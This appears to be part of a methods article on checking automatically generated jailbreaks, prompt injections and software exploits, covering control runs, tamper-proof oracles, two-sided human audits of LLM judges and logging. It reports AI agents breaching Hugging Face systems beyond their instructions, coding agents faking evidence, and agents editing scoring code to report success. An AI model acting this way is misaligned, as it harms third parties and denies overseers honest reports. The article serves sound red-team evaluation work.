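The legal risk may also vary between researchers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. A researcher without a well-known employer might find it harder to convince a victim that an agent had acted outside its instructions.

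Restricted access also makes outside investigators dependent on the company they are investigating. METR couldn't query the research model that did most of the damage. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage future invitations influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. According to The Decoder, METR called in late July, before starting work at OpenAI, for deeper investigations that trace such behaviour back to the model's training and may take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information. Few independent researchers could do comparable work without an invitation. METR estimates that its six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

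## How should a generated attack be checked before anyone relies on it?

No single check catches all the errors described so far. A judge can misread a reply, a coding agent can fake its evidence, and a target can fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the attack. A tester can catch most of these errors by working through eight steps in order:

| Step | Error it catches | If the target is a model | If the target is software |
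|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and success criterion | changing the goal after seeing the results | say what reply or action counts | name the security effect and the attacker's access |
| 2. Use an oracle the generator can't write to | faked evidence | possible if the target takes actions | a secret, a planted file or a database record |
| 3. Run controls that should fail | success that doesn't depend on the attack or the flaw | the plain request; a harmless request | harmless input; a repaired version |
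| 4. Repeat from a clean state | luck, and leftovers from earlier runs | many new conversations | several fresh installations |
| 5. Cut the attack to its smallest working form | crediting the wrong part of the attack | needs repeated trials for every cut | often needs one trial per cut |
| 6. Have a person confirm cause and impact | judge errors, and effects that harm nobody | a sample of flagged and unflagged replies | each exploit, or each oracle and test environment |
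| 7. Repeat with another generator and judge | habits of one generator or judge | needed to call one target weaker | not needed to prove one flaw |
| 8. Keep full logs | errors that nobody noticed during the run | needed | needed |

Software and agents that act through tools usually allow an exact oracle, such as checking whether a file changed or whether the agent forwarded an email. A chatbot that only writes text may have no exact oracle, so the result depends much more on the human check.

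### Before the run

A claim about an attack should be specific enough to test, for example that the attack gets a usable answer, by an expert's standard, to at least 30% of 200 listed requests within ten attempts each. "This attack jailbreaks the target" is too vague to check. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend choosing the aggregation rule, which turns the results of single attempts into a rate, in advance so that testers can't try several rules and report the most impressive number.

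The most recent official guidance on automated testing is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It describes preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before testing the model. It also recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. For an attack, this means choosing the best version on one set of requests and reporting its success rate on another.

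The usual test sets are too small for that split. With 100 requests, only 20 to 30 would remain for the final result, and a success rate near one half would have a standard error of 9 to 11 percentage points. Even with 150 requests, 75 successes give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set usually matters more. A red team with 100 requests should therefore tune on far fewer than 70.

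The generator should have no way to alter the success check or learn its secret. For exploits, the challenges described earlier achieve this with a random secret. Some flaws neither crash the program nor let the attacker run new code, such as when a web application shows one customer another customer's records. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tests for these by planting a unique marker in the protected record and checking whether it appears in the response the attacker receives. It detects forbidden changes by inspecting the database directly. An older method reports a breach if the attacker's response is similar enough to a legitimate one, but a fixed similarity threshold produces false alarms.

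The same idea works for prompt injection. A tester can put a unique string in a private file and search the agent's outgoing messages for it. If the target only writes text, the closest substitute is a judge that was not used in the search for attacks, followed by a human audit.

The tester should also confirm that an outsider could send the attack. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* found that even widely used attack programs often fail to exclude control tokens that no user can type. It proposes storing each attack as ordinary text that a user could enter in a chat.

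### Runs that should fail

A control run repeats the test with something essential missing. If the test still reports success, the success didn't depend on the missing part.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) applied such controls to the output of LLM-driven systems described as validating vulnerabilities. It ran five PoCs against patched versions of the software, and four still produced the signal that was meant to prove the flaw was present. One of them concerned OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. Triggering the real flaw requires a malformed message from the other side of a connection, but the PoC passed an empty value directly to one of the library's functions, which crashes every version.

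The study also tried matched harmless inputs on 19 of the 34 cases that had produced a signal. Nine passed this control, but in seven the oracle reported success for the harmless input too. The control didn't suit two others, and a build error prevented it in the last. So the oracle failed in 7 of the 16 cases where the control gave a result. In those seven, the signal was no evidence of a flaw, though some of the flaws may still be real. The other 15 cases still need individual analysis, so the failure rate for the whole collection may be different.

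*PoCo* (2025) routinely uses the comparison described earlier, with a repaired version, to check smart contract exploits, and it uses the same test configuration for both versions.

The patch may have broken something the PoC needs without fixing the flaw. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tries to deal with this by running the PoC on the patched program, then removing the patch and running it again. The flaw must disappear and then return. This rules out some accidents, such as a target that had already stopped working before the tester applied the patch. But a bad patch would still pass this test, because removing it also restores whatever it broke.

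Ordinary use of the patched program is a better check. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) accepts a patch only if the program builds, the PoC causes no relevant crash in ten runs, and the project's own tests still pass, including those the developers added with their fix. The paper evaluates patches, but someone checking an exploit can use the same tests to find out whether the patched program still works.

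An agent that looks for vulnerabilities should also be tested on cases with nothing to find. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) asked an agent to identify which flaw a Linux software update had fixed, and included five updates that had fixed none. The agent answered "unknown" for all five. In two of them the old and new programs were identical, so there was nothing to misinterpret, but the other three contained between 20 and 727 changed functions. This is encouraging, although five correct answers are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 45%.

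Developers usually cannot fix one weakness in a language model without changing something else, so a chatbot needs different controls. One is to send the plain request as many times as the attack. Another is to keep the attack's wording but replace the harmful request with a harmless one. If the judge still reports success, it may be reacting to the menacing style. A tester can also replace the target with a short program that repeats the attack back or returns a fixed refusal. This control requires almost no resources, and any success the judge reports must be the judge's error.

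### Repeating the attack and cutting it down

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* uses ten runs because some flaws depend on timing and don't appear every time. Ten runs are enough for a PoC that works half the time. If it works in only 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that all ten will fail and the tester will wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone. The tester should therefore measure the PoC's success rate on the vulnerable version before deciding how many runs the repaired version needs.

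Each run should start from a fresh installation or a new conversation. Otherwise, a file, password or remark left over from an earlier attempt may help the attack succeed.

Once the attack works reliably enough to measure, the tester can find out which parts of it matter. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens prompts with delta debugging, a method that Zeller and Hildebrandt developed to find the smallest input that makes a program fail. The algorithm removes part of the input and tests what is left. If the failure still occurs, it keeps the shorter input and continues. If not, it restores the part and tries smaller pieces. It stops when removing any remaining piece would stop the failure.

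This works well for a crash that happens every time, if the tester checks that the shorter input still triggers the same flaw. It is harder with a chatbot. Suppose a story of 20 sentences gets a harmful answer one time in five. As with testing a fix, the tester needs 14 failures in a row to be reasonably sure that deleting a sentence has lowered the success rate. Testing every sentence this way could take 280 queries, and if no sentence mattered, the tester would still wrongly keep about one. That is little work for an attack that a developer plans to spend weeks defending against. If the story shrinks to the plain request, the developer should work on the topic rather than the story.

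### What people have to check

To check an exploit, the reviewer follows the path from the attacker's input to the faulty code and confirms that a realistic attacker could supply that input without special privileges. To check a chatbot's reply, the reviewer must know the subject well enough to tell whether the answer would be of any use, because someone without that knowledge can only report that the chatbot complied.

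People can also audit an oracle by checking a sample of the exploits it accepts instead of every one. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which measures how attackers can lead coding agents to introduce vulnerabilities, reran the PoCs for 100 cases that its oracle had marked as vulnerable, each on a freshly installed target, and confirmed all 100. The oracle's false-alarm rate is therefore probably below about 3% for the five kinds of flaw in the sample.

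That audit included no cases that the oracle had marked as secure. The paper argues that the oracle can't be missing flaws systematically, because it accepts at least one working PoC for every case in the benchmark. But this shows only that the oracle can recognise one exploit of each flaw, not how often it would miss a different one.

### A two-sided audit

In a hypothetical audit, a generator makes 1,000 attempts and the judge flags 300 as successful. People then check random samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged attempts. They find 60 real successes in the flagged sample and five in the unflagged sample that the judge missed.

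The flagged attempts are 30% of the total and the unflagged ones 70%, so the estimated success rate is

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.035 = 21.5%.

The judge counted 30% of the attempts as successes. If people had checked only those flagged attempts, they would have removed the false alarms and reported 0.3 × 0.60 = 18%, which treats every unflagged attempt as a failure. The 5% miss rate applies to 700 unflagged attempts, so it adds about 35 successes to the 180 among the flagged ones.

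Both samples are small, so the estimate needs an interval. Each group contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its share:

0.3² × (0.60 × 0.40) / 100 + 0.7² × (0.05 × 0.95) / 100 ≈ 0.00045.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 17% to 26%, which excludes the judge's 30%. Just over half of the variance comes from the unflagged group, although that group contains only a sixth of the successes.

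The judge was still useful, because without it people would have had to check about 376 randomly chosen attempts instead of 200 to get an equally narrow interval.

The same 200 labels can also produce a badly wrong answer if someone uses the raw counts to estimate the judge's error rates for the formula in the earlier section on judges. The judge flagged 60 of the 65 real successes and 40 of the 135 failures. Those counts give a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the formula then gives a success rate of about 0.6%. These rates are wrong because the audit deliberately sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged attempts, although the run had far more unflagged ones. With each group weighted by its real size, the rates are 84% and 15%, and the formula gives 21.5% again.

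Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for that formula's estimate that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They also suggest starting with a pilot of about ten real successes and ten failures, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels. A pilot would have changed little in the invented audit, because an equal split of the 200 checks between flagged and unflagged attempts is already close to the best one.

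For the calculation to hold, the people checking must choose attempts at random, and they shouldn't know which ones the judge flagged, since that could influence them. If the 1,000 attempts consist of ten tries at each of 100 goals, tries at the same goal will tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval should be wider.

An any-of-K rate needs its own audit, because the chance of missing a success grows with the number of replies per goal. If 5% of unflagged replies are real successes and a goal has ten unflagged replies, there could be a 40% chance that the judge missed at least one.

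### What a second LLM can add

A second language model can read thousands of replies or PoCs in the time a person needs for a few. It can check an exploit for hard-coded results, rerun it in a clean workspace, or flag replies where it disagrees with the first judge. When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong by any single criterion, so those replies are a good place for people to start reviewing.

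Agreement between two models is less informative, because they may make the same mistakes. Of the 300 flagged attempts in the invented audit, about 180 are real and 120 are false alarms, so the first judge's precision is 60%. Suppose a second model confirms 95% of the real ones. If it also accepts 30% of the false alarms, it agrees with the first judge on 207 attempts (69%), of which 83% are real. If it shares most of the first judge's errors and accepts 90% of the false alarms, it agrees on 279 attempts (93%), but only 61% of those are real, which is barely better than the first judge alone.

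*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two judges both ranked the less accurate model higher. They graded two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. One judge was a newer Gemma model, so it evidently didn't favour its own family. The questions tested knowledge rather than attacks, but a judge that reads one target's style better than another's would distort a comparison of attack success rates in the same way.

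Correcting for the judges' errors made that comparison worse when Fiedler used the same error rates for both models. Gemma 3 then appeared to be 33 or 22 points behind, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues had shown that error rates measured on one set of replies can carry over to another, but their result assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is right. In Fiedler's biology test, the errors also depended on which model wrote the reply. A tester who compares two targets should therefore have humans audit each one separately.

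Erez and colleagues had some reason to trust their verifier, which was also a language model, because they had compared it with a human checker. Once people have measured such a verifier's errors on some replies, it can check many more of the same kind. But if people review only the replies on which the two models disagree, they will miss any error that both models make, so they also need to review a random sample of the replies on which the models agree.

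Using a second generator is a separate check that tests whether the result depends on the first generator's tendencies. This check should use the crossed design described earlier. A second generator isn't needed to prove a single software flaw with a sound oracle.

### What to keep in the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail result shows too little about how an agent reached it. Their examples include agents that changed the scoring code to report success, and refusals that a benchmark counted as failures. Errors and ambiguities in one set of simulated airline tasks had hidden nearly half of what the agents could reliably do. They recommend logging everything the agent received, each action it took and its final answer, along with the grader's input, instructions and decision.

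The purpose of a log analysis determines how sensitive the search should be. To find a rare and dangerous act, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise making the search as sensitive as possible, because a person can easily check the few cases it finds. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts from the purpose of the analysis, and develops a refusal scanner as its example. Such a scanner could also be run on a generator's logs to separate attacks that failed from attacks that the generator refused to write.

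An outsider should be able to recompute the result from the logs. For the invented audit, the logs should include the 1,000 attempts, the judge's verdict on each, which 200 attempts people checked, and the labels those people gave. They should also include the exact model version, the company serving it and all the settings. The International Network's guidance warns that replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, and that a provider may serve a degraded form of a model without saying so.

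### How official guidance compares

No official guidance covers this whole procedure. The network's document recommends much of it: defining what is being measured, validating an automated judge against human labels on a representative sample, reporting uncertainty, and reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. But it explicitly excludes red-team testing, most evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results. It also suggests using several judges and measuring their agreement, which is useful for finding problems but would not have caught the error in Fiedler's biology test.

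NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft that the US standards agency published in January 2026 and opened for comment until the end of March. The draft sets out practices for choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of test later. A companion document, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 AI models to show that a more elaborate statistical model can often measure uncertainty more precisely.

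These documents are most useful for planning a test, handling data and keeping records. The research on software exploits is a better guide to control runs and oracles that are hard to cheat. Fiedler's checklist adds missing guidance on judges. Under it, researchers should state whether they have corrected the judge's scores, report the judge's error rates with intervals, and show whether those rates differ between the models they compare. If the rates look bad, the checklist's advice is to weaken the claim rather than choose the correction that gives the best result.

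### What the checks cost

Human time is the main resource that checking requires. At five minutes per reply, the 200 checks in the hypothetical audit would take about 17 hours, or twice that if two people label every reply. Replies on dangerous subjects also require expert labellers, who are scarcer than ordinary ones.

Running exploits automatically is much cheaper. Finding and testing flaws in OpenBSD with Antiproof, a system built by Shakevsky and colleagues, cost $612 and produced 65 accepted exploits, about $9 each. Each accepted exploit cost just over $1 for vLLM and about $150 for FreeBSD, where only three passed. Manual review was the bottleneck, so the team concentrates it on the oracles and test environments.

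Building repaired versions also takes work. *From Runnable to Verifiable* had to create them case by case, sometimes replacing a single package and sometimes changing the whole system image.

The International Network still considers it an open question which practices a team with little money should put first. The controls without an attack are a sensible start because they need no extra labels and can end the investigation early. The human check of both flagged and unflagged results comes next. Such a team can leave out the second generator if it claims only that one attack works, but not if it wants to rank two targets.

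### The minimum to disclose

Any report on a generated attack should give the success criterion, the exact version and settings of the target, the number of attempts (including discarded ones), and how the judge or oracle was checked. Other requirements depend on the claim.

A researcher who claims that *this attack works* should provide the attack, or say who can obtain it and why it isn't public. They should also report how often the attack succeeded from a clean state, the results of the controls, what access the attacker needs, and who confirmed the cause and the harm. This claim doesn't require a success rate over a large set of goals.

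A researcher who claims that *this target is weaker* should use the same goals, number of attempts and success criterion for both targets, and report the result for every pairing of generator and target. Each target needs its own two-sided audit. The report should give an interval for the difference between the two success rates, which is wider than the interval for either rate. If both targets had audits like the invented one, their estimated rates would have to differ by about 6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

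A researcher who claims that a defence holds should describe the strongest attackers who tried to break it, what they knew about it and how many attempts they made. The researcher should also report the success rate of the same attacks without the defence, the share of ordinary tasks that the target still completes, and the goals for which the generator refused to write attacks. People should mainly check the attempts that the judge did not flag as successful. If the judge flags none of 1,000 attempts and people find no successes in a random 100 of them, up to about 30 of the 1,000 could still have succeeded, at 95% confidence.
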